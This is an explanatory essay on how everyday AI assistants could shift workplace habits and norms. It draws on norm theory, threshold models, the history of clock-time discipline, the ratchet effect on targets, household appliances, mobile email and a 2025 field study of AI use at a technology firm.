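# How everyday AI assistants change norms and habits

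## Everyday assistants, habits and norms

An everyday AI assistant is software that helps with low-stakes tasks, such as drafting, summarising, searching, scheduling and navigating, and that the user may ignore. Much of it is built into programs people already had, such as email, video calls and maps. A single use changes almost nothing, but the same small use, repeated many times a day by many people, can change how fast everyone expects an answer, how they write to one another and what they still do for themselves.

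When a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday suits, the mail program suggests "Thursday works for me" and one or two alternatives, and the recipient taps a suggestion, edits it or types something else. Meeting software transcribes a call and produces a page of decisions and tasks, which someone who missed the call can read instead of phoning colleagues. The next week, someone who could have attended stays away and reads the page too. A navigation app estimates the travel time on several routes and proposes the quickest, which the driver can leave at any junction. Each tool is optional and its mistakes do little harm, but its use also affects other people, such as the colleague who gets an answer within a minute, the people still in the meeting, and the residents of a side street that the app has begun to recommend.

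Some newer assistants can act for their users as well as make suggestions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defined an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out a series of actions for its user. Such systems had only just appeared in 2024. By early December 2026, the AI company OpenAI had held a press briefing on expanding personal agents, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report. With access to the right accounts, such an agent could send an email or buy a train ticket for its owner. An agent that confirms a dentist's appointment is still an everyday assistant, because the stakes are low and the owner can switch it off, but an agent that can move someone's savings without approval is not. For the study of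 habits, the main difference is that a suggested reply is sent only if the user taps it, while an agent may act unless someone stops it.

ChatGPT's user numbers give some idea of how widely AI assistants are used. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews reports that by early December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them paid. These are OpenAI's own counts. They include people who use ChatGPT for any purpose, however trivial, and leave out people who only use the suggestions built into other firms' mail programs and maps.

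Use at work is more uneven. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study by the polling firm Gallup and two partner organisations in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45% of workers used it monthly and another 10% had tried it for work only once or twice. Monthly use was 74% among workers with a graduate degree and 30% among high school graduates. The survey covered 38,375 adults, but they came from online panels rather than a random sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. By either measure, most American workers do not yet use AI regularly, so any new custom that depends on it will be strong in some offices and absent from others.

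*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### Habits and norms

A habit is something a person does regularly with little thought, whatever others do or expect. A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. The two can look the same to an observer, who in both cases sees many people doing the same thing.

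In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) distinguishes habits from social norms by people's reasons for following them. She calls a habit a custom when many people share it because it meets similar needs. For example, people put up umbrellas when it rains, and they would go on doing so if their neighbours stopped. People prefer to follow a social norm only if they hold two beliefs about their "reference network", the people whose conduct and opinion matter to them for that particular choice. The first is that most of the network follows the rule, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second, a normative expectation, is that most of the network thinks people ought to follow it. For the speed of an email reply, the network is probably one's team and clients rather than friends and neighbours.

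Fashions fall in between. A woman who buys very high heels because her circle wears them is acting on what others do, but nobody will scold her for flat shoes. Bicchieri's term for this is a descriptive norm. Applied to email, her scheme runs like this:

| Pattern | What the person's choice depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Habit or custom | Own needs | Tapping the suggested reply because it saves typing |
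| Descriptive norm | A belief that others do it | Sending one-line replies because the whole team now does |
| Social norm | That belief, plus a belief that others think one should | Answering within the hour because colleagues would think a slower answer rude |

In this account, to "prefer" an option means only to favor it all things considered, even if one likes it less. Bicchieri's example is someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. Similarly, someone who answers messages at nine in the evening may resent doing so but still prefer it to looking idle.

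The word "ought" also doesn't always express a norm. Friends may think a man ought to diet for his health, but they won't punish him if he doesn't. Similarly, "You'd save time if you used the drafts" is advice, whereas "You kept us all waiting" is a reproach, and people enforce norms through reproaches.

Bicchieri (2006) argues in *The Rules We Live By* that people follow many norms without thinking, so whether a behavior is automatic doesn't show whether it is a habit or a norm. A better test is whether the person would act differently if everyone else did. If a team went back to answering messages the next day, a member who had been following a norm would slow down, while one who replied quickly only out of habit would continue. A researcher cannot tell from a log of reply times whether someone is following a habit or a norm.

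### From one person's habit to everyone's

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) can help explain how a convenience for one person turns into a pattern for the whole group. It offers a simple model of yes-or-no choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also lists strikes, the spread of birth control through Korean villages, and walking out of a dull lecture. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person sees the benefits as outweighing the costs. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else does.

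In a hypothetical office, ten people answer email the next day. Their mail program then starts offering drafts, which could let anyone answer within the hour. Each person has a different threshold, the number of colleagues who must switch to faster replies before they do, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 switches first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to follow. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and after ten rounds the whole office answers within the hour.

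If the colleague who would have switched after one other person did now waits for two, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first person still switches, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows, and the other nine go on answering the next day. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, while the number of fast repliers drops from ten to one.

In Granovetter's notation the process is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. It stops when F(r) = r. In the first office, F(r) is greater than r until everyone has switched. In the second, only one person in ten has a threshold of 0.1 or lower, so the process stops at r = 0.1.

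An assistant lowers these thresholds because a quick reply takes less effort when a draft is already on the screen. Fewer colleagues then have to be sending quick replies before a person starts doing the same. In the second office, if the drafts saved one of the two waiting colleagues a little more effort and that person's threshold fell from 2 to 1, the other eight would follow.

A norm can therefore change although few people wanted it to. In the first office, only one person would have chosen fast replies unprompted. The other nine each made a sensible choice given what their colleagues were already doing, but that doesn't mean they wanted an office where everyone answers within the hour. Someone might like it best when everyone replies the next day, but still prefer replying fast to being the only slow person among fast colleagues. That person will switch if the others do, and will end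 up worse off than at the start. A norm can also persist when everyone would like to change it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group whose members all have a threshold of 1. They are all keen to act, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. In the same way, ten people who would all gladly swap a weekly meeting for a written summary may go on meeting for years.

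Similar groups can also end up behaving very differently, so it is risky to infer what people want from what they do. Granovetter imagined newspaper reports on two crowds of a hundred that differed by one person, in the same way as the two offices. One report would describe a mob of radicals, and the other a lone troublemaker watched by a crowd of solid citizens. A consultant comparing the two offices might just as easily report a "responsive culture" in one and resistance to technology in the other.

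This second lesson is weaker if people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In Granovetter's model, people always act when their threshold is met and never before. Macy and Evtushenko replaced that rule with a probability, so that people mostly respect their thresholds but sometimes act early, hold back or drop out. In their simulations much of the unpredictability disappeared, because one person acting early could carry the group past a gap in the thresholds. Suppose a colleague in the stuck office is waiting for two others to answer fast and sees only one. By their formula, at the lower of the two noise levels they mainly used, that colleague has about a 12% chance of answering fast anyway in any given round, so the office may not stay stuck. The effect of chance grows with the size of the group, so it is weaker in a team of ten than in a large firm. All of these results come from models,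 and Granovetter's original article included no test on real groups.

Thresholds also cover only half of what Bicchieri requires for a social norm, because they describe only how behaviour spreads. Fast replies in the first office begin as a descriptive norm. They become a social norm only when colleagues come to believe that one ought to answer within the hour, and think less of anyone who takes a day. Bicchieri allows that simple descriptive norms can become social norms once they pick up a symbolic meaning, as might happen if a quick answer came to stand for commitment.

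Some evidence suggests that employers expect more work where AI use is more common. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. Among those who said only a few people used it, 25% reported the same. Wider use could have raised expectations, but a single survey cannot establish which came first, and demanding employers may push AI hardest. An employer's demand also differs from a colleague's disapproval, even if the same person faces both.

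### Drift, and what people would endorse

Drift is a gradual change in habits or norms that nobody decided on as a whole. In the ten-person office, for example, nobody decided that everyone should answer within the hour. Norms often arise this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar, which people produce together without designing it, and adds that norms can't simply be changed on purpose, as laws can.

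Drift in norms can be good. Smoking in public without asking permission quickly went from ordinary to unacceptable, and many people were glad. Faster replies help customers who are waiting, and a decent summary may spare a parent the six o'clock call. The important questions are which changes assistants cause, how they cause them, and which ones the people affected would endorse.

It is hard to show that an assistant caused a change in habits or norms, because other conditions affect them too. Reply times may fall because the assistant drafts replies, or because the firm has cut staff and a new manager watches the inbox. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, make the general point that the social consequences of AI depend on the groups, organisations and norms it enters as well as on the technology, and that users often adapt, resist or repurpose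 a tool in ways its designers did not intend. Pressure to change can spread in a cascade among colleagues or come from above, as it did when employers tied work to clock time, and as it does in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, rate, reward or penalise work.

Endorsement is even harder to observe, because people may faithfully follow a norm they dislike. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people hold the same private view but each believes that the others don't share it. An office could keep up one-hour replies for years because each employee wrongly believes that the others want them. To find out, someone would have to ask people what they want and what they think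 their colleagues want, then compare the answers.

When people do object to such a change, they often say they have lost autonomy, by which they can mean different things: control over their pace and method, the capacity to judge for themselves, or the freedom to decline a tool without penalty. A person can easily lose one of these and keep another. A driver who follows the app everywhere remains free to ignore it, but may lose the ability to find the way without it. Someone in the ten-person office who writes every word unaided, but within the hour, has kept their own judgement and given up control of their pace. An employee whose manager insists on automatic meeting summaries is no longer free to decline them, yet may gain some control over the working day by spending two minutes reading a page instead of an hour in the meeting.

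## How clock time became a rule of working life

Clock time is an older example of a convenience that became a rule. In an English market town of the 1500s, people could hear the church bell strike the hour and ignore it, but three centuries later a mill worker who ignored the time could expect a fine. The best-known account of this change is the historian E. P. Thompson's *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* (1967). Time discipline is the expectation that people start, stop and pace their work by the clock. Thompson argued that employers, preachers and schoolteachers had to impose it on people who were used to working quite differently. Later historians have corrected his dates and his picture of life before the factory, but his account of employers has held up better.

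### Working by the task

Many communities have measured time by familiar jobs. Thompson's examples include Madagascar, where "a rice-cooking" meant about half an hour and frying a locust meant a moment. On the Aran Islands, off the west coast of Ireland, people told the time by the shadow of a doorpost on the kitchen floor. The playwright J. M. Synge, who stayed there, got his meals fairly regularly while the wind blew from the north and the south door stood open. When the wind changed, the old woman who cooked for him had to open the other door. She then had no shadow to go by and often made his tea at three o'clock instead of six.

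In task-orientation, people organise work by what needs doing rather than by measured hours. Fishermen go out with the tide, and farmers work late to get the grain in before a storm. Thompson thought such work made more sense to people than timed labour because they could see why it was necessary. They also drew no sharp line between working and socialising. He added that this way of working looks wasteful and slow to anyone used to the clock.

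A Yorkshire weaver who also farmed kept a diary in 1782 and 1783. On a rainy day he might weave nine yards of cloth. On 21 January he wove less than three, because his cow had calved and needed attention. The next day he walked to Halifax to buy medicine for her.

Craftsmen who controlled their own hours often spread their work just as unevenly over the week. They took Monday off, and sometimes Tuesday, then rushed to finish by Saturday. People called the custom Saint Monday, and Thompson found it among shoemakers, tailors, miners, printers, potters, weavers and cutlers. According to tradition, the handloom's rhythm matched a slow chant of "Plen-ty of Time" early in the week and "A day t'lat" (a day too late) by Thursday.

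In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, skilled men chose their own pace of work, but the children they employed had to follow it. The men spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking away the previous week's earnings, while the women and children had two fairly easy days. Everyone then worked fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day until Saturday.

### When time became the employer's money

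An employer who pays for a day's labour wants to know what the worker did that day. Thompson argued that people who work for wages feel a difference between their employer's time and their own, and that the employer has to make sure none of the time is wasted. Neither the employer nor the worker needs a clock for this. In the 1640s the Yorkshire farmer Henry Best was already measuring his fields in "dayworks", the number of days a good mower would need to mow them.

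Thompson illustrated the worker's side with a story Daniel Defoe told in 1724. An old wheelwright on a weekly wage was mending a cart by the road when a neighbour wished that God would speed his work. The old man replied that he didn't care whether God did or not, since it was day-work. A worker paid by time gains nothing by hurrying, so the employer has a reason to supervise.

The Crowley Iron Works was one of the first large manufacturing firms in England, and by 1700 its owner was governing it with a Law Book of more than 100,000 words. Crowley complained that day workers, with the help of his clerks, had charged him for far more time than they had worked. He therefore appointed a Monitor to keep a time-sheet for each of them, recording arrivals and departures to the minute. A day from five in the morning to eight at night, less an hour and a half for meals, counted as thirteen and a half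 hours of work. Time spent in alehouses and coffee houses, or on smoking, singing, reading the news or quarrelling, did not count.

A warden rang the bell at five in the morning for work, at eight for breakfast and at half past eight for work again. He rang it at noon for dinner, at one for work and at eight at night for going home. Every Tuesday he handed in the accounts with a signed statement that he had drawn them up without favour or ill will.

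Some of the clerks had got round the system by going by a slow clock at the start of the day and a fast one at the end. In a later addition to the rules, Crowley forbade anyone to use any clock but the Monitor's, which only the clock-keeper could alter. The warden had to keep the watch locked up so that nobody could tamper with it.

Rules like these worked only as long as someone enforced them. The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood, who had no machinery to set the pace, tried giving punctual workers presents and praise and docked the pay of late ones. He also introduced the first recorded system of clocking in. Thompson wrote that Wedgwood's potters seem to have gone back to many of their old ways once he was no longer there.

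### Sermons, schools and courts

Thompson also asked how people came to keep to the clock without supervision, and part of his answer was religion. In the 1670s, long before an ordinary craftsman could afford a watch, the Puritan preacher Richard Baxter told readers to account for every hour. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, rose at four every morning until he was eighty and ordered the boys at his school to do the same. Benjamin Franklin gave the same advice without the religious grounds, in the phrase "Time is Money".

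Schools taught punctuality and constant work from an early age. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at four and keeping them busy for at least twelve hours a day, so that they would grow to find constant work agreeable. At a Methodist school for poor girls in Yorkshire, a girl who came late on a Sunday lost her place and had to walk last the following week. Such a punishment taught her classmates that people ought to be on time, a belief that makes punctuality a social norm and not just a habit.

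The law helped employers too. In 1725 a Lancashire wage order set the summer working day from five in the morning to between seven and eight at night, with a penny deducted for each hour missed. As late as 1853 and 1854, pottery owners had workers fined or imprisoned for breach of contract when they neglected their work, often on a Monday or Tuesday.

There is much less evidence of what workers themselves came to believe. Sermons and school rules show what preachers and teachers wanted, but Thompson noted that a Manchester clergyman who preached early rising in 1755 seems to have converted few local weavers. Thompson also admitted that nobody can measure one worker's sense of time, let alone a million workers'.

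### Fighting about time

In the early textile mills, some masters tried to keep knowledge of the time to themselves. A witness from one mill recalled that in summer the workers worked for as long as they could see. Apart from the master and his son, only one man had a watch, and the master took it from him because he had told the others the time. Another witness said that managers in Dundee put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry watches because they might lose their jobs. A parliamentary committee heard about a clock whose minute hand dropped three minutes at once, which cut a half-hour dinner break to twenty-seven minutes.

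Thompson wrote that workers at first resisted the new discipline, but later fought "not against time, but about it". A weaver who kept Saint Monday, spending the day in the alehouse instead of working, was fighting against time. He rejected the idea that the employer owned his hours, and would hardly have counted minutes. Workers who fought about time accepted that the employer bought their hours, and argued over how many, at what price and by whose clock. On a strike placard from Todmorden, a mill town in the Pennines, workers threatened the engine tender for running the engine ten minutes over.

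Thompson described this change across three generations of factory workers. Masters taught the first generation the importance of time. The second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Overtime only makes sense if both sides agree on normal hours, so by then the workers had adopted their employers' way of counting time and were using it against them. Workers who had lost control of their pace during the day could now use clock time to argue over when the day should end.

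### Checking the argument against court records

Thompson relied mainly on songs, tracts, rulebooks and recollections, which were often biased. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth looked for evidence he could count. In *Time and Work in Eighteenth-Century London* (1998), he used reports of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw the thief. His method resembles modern surveys in which researchers ask people what they were doing at a randomly chosen hour. He obtained just over 2,000 observations from 7,650 cases, some from 1749–1763 and the rest from 1799–1803.

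Voth found that the working day hardly changed between the 1750s and 1800, but the working week and year changed a great deal. Witnesses started work shortly before seven in the 1750s and at about half past six in 1800, and his best estimate for both periods is eleven hours of work a day, excluding meals. In the 1750s, the odds of finding a witness at work on a Monday were 0.59 times the odds on other days, almost as low as on a Sunday (0.52). The odds were similarly low on holy days. By 1800, Mondays and holy days no longer differed from other days by more than chance could explain.

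Voth turned these results into yearly hours by assuming that people took all such days off in the 1750s and that by 1800 they rested only on Sundays and seven days at Christmas, Easter and Whitsun:

- 1750s: (365 − 52 Sundays − 52 Mondays − 53 holy days) × 11 hours = 208 × 11 = 2,288 hours
- 1800: (365 − 52 Sundays − 7 holy days) × 11 hours = 306 × 11 = 3,366 hours

These are Voth's lower estimates for London. If some people worked on rest days in both periods, the figures become 2,631 and 3,538. For England as a whole, where farm workers had always had fewer days off, he put the rise at 20 to 27%. In a later book, which added evidence from the northern counties and covered the period up to 1830, he put it at about 20%.

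The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The calculation treats every Monday in the 1750s as a day off, although many witnesses worked on Mondays. Court records also overrepresent some kinds of work, because a shopkeeper is more likely to see a theft than someone weaving in an attic. Most of the witnesses were men, and women in the same court's records do not seem to have taken Mondays off even in the 1750s.

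Still, Voth's results support Thompson on two points. Some Londoners did keep Saint Monday, and the working year did get longer. Voth and Thompson disagree about when Saint Monday declined. Voth concluded that it had nearly disappeared by 1800, and he found that repair workers on a Cheshire canal worked as many days on Mondays as on other weekdays in 1801. Tiratelli (2022), in *The Working Week in the Long Nineteenth Century*, used the dates of political events instead and concluded that the custom was still widespread in the early nineteenth century and then declined slowly. Thompson cited Sheffield steelworks that still set Mondays aside for repairs in 1874. The custom probably ended at different times in different trades.

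### Clocks before factories

The geographers Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift challenged the idea that factories brought clock time to people who had managed without it. Their 1996 paper, *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'*, addressed Thompson's argument directly, and their 2009 book, *Shaping the Day*, is a full history of English and Welsh timekeeping. They found from parish accounts that church clocks became much more common in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In Bristol, knowing the time was already a routine part of daily life by the end of the Middle Ages.

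Thompson studied clock and watch ownership closely, and he was probably right that few labourers owned either before the late eighteenth century. But people could know the time without owning a clock. According to the University of Bristol's research project website *Early Modern Timekeeping*, they mostly heard the hour from public bells, and most clock faces had only an hour hand. History Today's *Timekeeping in Early Modern England* quotes a servant who testified in 1563 that her mistress's lover had left at about three of the clock in the morning, though she dated his visits by a feast day and a fair.

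People also used clock time for their own purposes. By 1500 families had a custom of writing the times of their children's births in bibles, according to the family-history magazine *Who Do You Think You Are?* In *What clocks tell us*, a review of *Shaping the Day*, Gaukroger (2010) singles out the book's attention to uses of clock time outside institutions. One of the book's themes is diary-keeping, which people did without being forced to by an employer.

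### How regular was rural work?

The historian Mark Hailwood (2020) tested Thompson's account of rural life, again using court testimony. In *Time and Work in Rural England, 1500–1700*, he found that country people were fairly familiar with clock time and worked more regularly than Thompson had thought. He concluded that long hours and work discipline may have had roots in traditional rural life.

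Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues (2025), in *Rhythms of Work*, extended this to 9,650 tasks mentioned incidentally in criminal courts, church courts and coroners' inquests. The records include an hour for 1,256 of the tasks. The researchers left out tasks that were part of a crime, because theft was more common at night, and gave women's tasks extra weight so that both sexes counted equally. The result looks rather like a modern working day. People were busiest from eight until noon, slowed down over dinner until about two, and were busy again until six.

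About 62% of tasks fell between six in the morning and six in the evening, and the rest were spread over the evening, the night and the early hours. In winter people started later but did not finish earlier. Male labourers did about a quarter of their tasks outside those twelve hours, while female servants did more than half. *Daylight Hours and Work Hours in Early Modern England* (Hailwood, 2016) drew on only 186 timed activities, and most work in that sample seemed to fall between eight and four. The larger collection showed a good deal more evening work.

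Whittle and colleagues found no sign of Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off work. In their weighted totals, Saturday had the most tasks (818), followed by Monday (737), while Tuesday had 536. Monday was also busier than average in the towns in their sample, and artisans worked that day like everyone else.

This evidence counts against Thompson's description of work before the factory as a cycle of idleness and rush, though he did write that field labourers had no Saint Monday. It is weaker evidence about any one person's week. If one weaver stops on Tuesday for a sick cow and another on Thursday to help with the harvest, the county totals look smooth even though neither man works regularly. A holiday that everyone took on the same day would show up in the totals, but no such holiday appears there.

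Regular hours are also different from enforced ones. Hailwood describes a woman travelling through Devon in 1670 whose mare needed a shoe. The village blacksmith refused to get up for her near daybreak, and she found another smith in the next village an hour after sunrise. The first smith may have kept very regular hours, but he kept them because they suited him and could turn a customer away, while workers at Crowley's could not refuse work at five in the morning.

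### What survives of Thompson's account

Time discipline came from employment by the day, backed by courts, schools and sermons, all of which used the clock. The clock alone was not enough. Thompson himself thought that most English parishes had a church clock by 1600, yet a century later Crowley still needed a monitor, a warden, a bell and a weekly sworn account to get his thirteen and a half hours. The historians' corrections count most against the simpler claim that the factory clock changed people by itself. Thompson did not quite make that claim, since his list of what had formed the new habits included supervision, fines, wages, preaching, schooling and the suppression of fairs as well as bells and clocks.

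Clocks also did people a lot of good. In 1664 Richard Palmer of Wokingham, in Berkshire, left land to pay for a bell at eight every evening and four every morning from September to March. He hoped it would get his neighbours to bed and up to work in good time, and help strangers out on a winter night know how late it was and find their way. People who share a measure of time can meet at a market or run a mill together, and workers can hold an employer to an agreed finishing time. Without one, nobody could have enforced the later legal limits on factory hours.

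### How far the comparison with assistants goes

The history suggests looking beyond the tool to managers' demands when an office changes its habits. English people lived with public clocks long before employers docked their pay by the minute. Similarly, an assistant that drafts replies may be in everyone's mail program for years without changing how quickly people have to answer. A manager who starts asking why a reply took until the afternoon, or who puts response times into performance reviews, is enforcing a standard of time, as Crowley did with the clock.

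It also matters who controls the tool and its records. A mill worker with a watch could catch a master who had put the factory clock back. Today an employer may choose an assistant's default settings and keep logs of how staff use it, and employees who can't see those logs are in much the same position as the workers without watches. As with clocks, they may do better to bargain over how the assistant is used than to reject it.

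In other respects, clocks and assistants are very different:

| | Clock | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What people get from it | The hour | A draft, summary, route or schedule |
| Whether everyone gets the same | Yes, if it keeps good time | No, the result varies with the user and the request |
| Whether others notice | A whole town hears the bell | Colleagues often cannot tell |
| Use to someone on their own | Limited, since much of its value lies in meeting others on time | Considerable, since it saves effort whatever others do |
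| Part in the work | Measures how long it takes | Does some of it |

Clocks give everyone the same reading, so two workers could compare watches and find out that the master was cheating. Two people who ask an assistant about the same dispute may get different answers, and neither can easily tell whether the tool has nudged them. An assistant that writes a message also sets the greeting, the tone and perhaps the argument. Clocks have no such influence on what people write to each other, so the history of timekeeping is little help in predicting how assistants will affect language or judgement.

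Whether people know a tool is in use affects how expectations grow. Everyone in Wokingham heard the bell and knew that the neighbours had heard it too. But someone who gets a polished answer within ten minutes may not know that software drafted it, and may conclude that conscientious colleagues answer that quickly.

Finally, an assistant can save labour, which a clock cannot do. Crowley faced a similar problem when some of his men claimed "a sort of right to loyter" because they could do enough work in less time than the others. He refused because he thought they owed him the full thirteen and a half hours however fast they worked. A weaver at piece rates who finished early could go home or weave more cloth for more money. A salaried employee who finishes a report in half the time with an assistant is closer to Crowley's men, and whether the spare hours belong to the employee or the employer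 depends on what they agree or what the employer comes to expect.

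## How saved time turns into higher expectations

Suppose an AI assistant cuts the time a salaried employee spends on email from two hours a day to one. She can use the spare hour to rest. She can also use it to do better work, such as reading a contract a second time, or more work, such as answering another client's questions. Most people would probably do some of each. The extra work is the easiest for others to see, and they may come to expect it.

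### What decides where the hour goes

As in the weavers' day, people paid by the piece have much more reason than people on a fixed salary to produce more in the time they save. How much more they produce also depends on whether there is more work to do. A receptionist who greets forty visitors a day can't greet sixty just because her emails take less time, but most software teams want to build more features than they will ever finish.

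*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) presents a small economic model of this choice. A worker's wellbeing is U = u(C, L, M), where C is what the worker can afford to buy, L is leisure, and M is how fulfilling the work is, averaged over the hours spent on each task. When an assistant speeds up a task, the worker produces more per hour, which is a reason to work more if extra output brings extra pay. The worker can also produce the same amount with less effort, which is a reason to relax. Suh and Oh expect the second reason to be stronger for salaried staff with fixed quotas.

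The model allows for two other outcomes. If the assistant takes over drudgery, the worker may spend more time on fulfilling tasks and be better off even though output and hours don't change. But writing prompts, checking results and coordinating with colleagues also take time, and if they take more time than the assistant saves, the job becomes slower. All of this assumes that the quota stays the same.

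### The ratchet

The ratchet effect is the process by which higher output this period becomes the target for the next. A simple formula describes it:

new target = old target + λ × (output − old target)

Whoever sets the target raises it by a share, λ (lambda), of the extra output. If λ is 0, the target never moves, and if λ is 1, this week's output becomes next week's target.

Suppose a support worker has a target of 20 customer questions a day. Without an assistant, each question takes 24 minutes, so 20 fill an eight-hour day. An assistant cuts this to 16 minutes, so the worker can answer 30 a day. If the worker does so and λ = 0.5, the next target is 20 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 25. If the worker keeps answering 30, the next two targets are 27.5 and 28.75.

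| Round | Target per day | Time needed with the assistant | Time left in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min |
| 1 | 25 | 6 h 40 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 2 | 27.5 | 7 h 20 min | 40 min |
| 3 | 28.75 | 7 h 40 min | 20 min |

Each round halves the time the worker could have kept. After n rounds the target is 30 − 10 × 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 30. A smaller λ slows this but does not stop it. With λ = 0.1, the first three targets are 21, 21.9 and 22.71, and the target after ten rounds is about 26.5.

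A worker who expects the target to rise with output has a reason to answer only 20 tickets and hide the time saved. The target then stays at 20 and the worker has more than two and a half hours of rest a day, but customers wait as long as before. A worker who spends the saved time on more careful answers will also stay at 20, and a manager who counts only tickets will see no benefit from the assistant.

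The formula can also lower a target. If the assistant breaks down when the target is 27.5 and the worker manages only 24 tickets, the next target is 25.75. A manager who never lowers targets would keep it at 27.5, more like a mechanical ratchet. The targets are hardest to meet for colleagues without the assistant. At 24 minutes a ticket, they need ten hours to meet a target of 25 and eleven and a half to meet a target of 28.75.

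Employers may write such targets down or order staff to use AI, but unwritten targets can rise in the same way, such as the reply time a client has got used to or someone's own idea of a decent day's work.

### Household appliances

Standards can rise even when no manager raises them, as happened with housework. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives stayed so busy while their homes filled with machines. Part of her answer was that people expected more. Once washing was easier, they changed their clothes and sheets more often.

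Cowan also pointed out that much of the labour the new goods saved had been done by people other than the housewife. Gas and oil stoves spared husbands and sons from chopping and carrying wood. Many families had sent their laundry out or hired a laundress, but once they had a washing machine, the housewife did the laundry herself. By 1950, in Cowan's account, one housewife could provide a middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four a century earlier. That was a huge gain, but it gave her little more free time.

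*Time Spent in Housework* (1974), by the sociologist Joann Vanek, compared time-use studies from several decades. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Time spent on laundry rose, and Vanek suggested that this was because families owned more clothes and washed them more often. Women with jobs spent only about 26 hours a week on housework.

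The economist Valerie Ramey got a different result in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She estimated that prime-age women's housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and another twelve by 2005. The results differ partly because Vanek mainly compared full-time housewives, while Ramey averaged over all prime-age women, more and more of whom had jobs. If employed women do half as much housework, the average can fall even though no housewife's week gets shorter.

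Ramey also found that prime-age men's housework rose by about thirteen hours a week over the century. Average housework time across the whole population rose slightly. Ramey and Vanek disagree about women's hours, but neither found that appliances had reduced the total. These studies can't show what would have happened without the appliances, because families, domestic service and women's employment were also changing.

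### Mobile email

Phones with email gave office workers a similar convenience in the 2000s. Melissa Mazmanian, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates interviewed 48 professionals, including investment bankers and lawyers, for *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013). The professionals liked their devices, which let them leave the office without worrying, deal with a message in a taxi, and decide for themselves when to answer.

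Each professional had more control over individual messages. But answering at ten in the evening also showed colleagues that they could get an answer then. As more people did so, they came to expect it of each other and found it harder to stop working. Mazmanian and her colleagues called this a paradox because people who had chosen to work anywhere and at any time ended up working everywhere and all the time. They lost control over their pace of work, and in particular over their evenings.

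In Granovetter's terms, the device lowered each person's threshold for replying at night, and every late reply brought someone else closer to their own threshold. The professionals rarely blamed the device or their employer, because they saw their constant availability as a personal choice and a sign of commitment. Interviews can explain how people came to feel this way but can't measure how many extra hours they worked. Bankers and corporate lawyers already had long days and impatient clients before mobile email.

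### Evidence that AI assistants add work

Something similar happened at an American technology company of about 200 people, where employees had broad access to AI tools and could decide how to use them. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company from April to December 2025. Ye was regularly on site, watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She described the results in an interview with Laura Counts, also of the school.

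Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. They did work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, just before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them, so their breaks gradually filled with work. They also kept several jobs going at once, for example by letting an AI agent run while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

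Most people enjoyed this at the time and talked about momentum. When Ye asked them to look back on their work as a whole, some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work. He can get a lot done on two or three projects at once, but after an hour or two he has almost no mental energy left for the day.

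Ye thinks expectations can then reset, so that extra effort becomes the standard and people feel pressure to do still more. But she and Ranganathan did not measure anyone's targets. They studied one company, in an industry with plenty of unfinished work, and had no similar company without AI to compare it with. Their study is good evidence that work can spread without anyone ordering it, but it can't show how often this happens.

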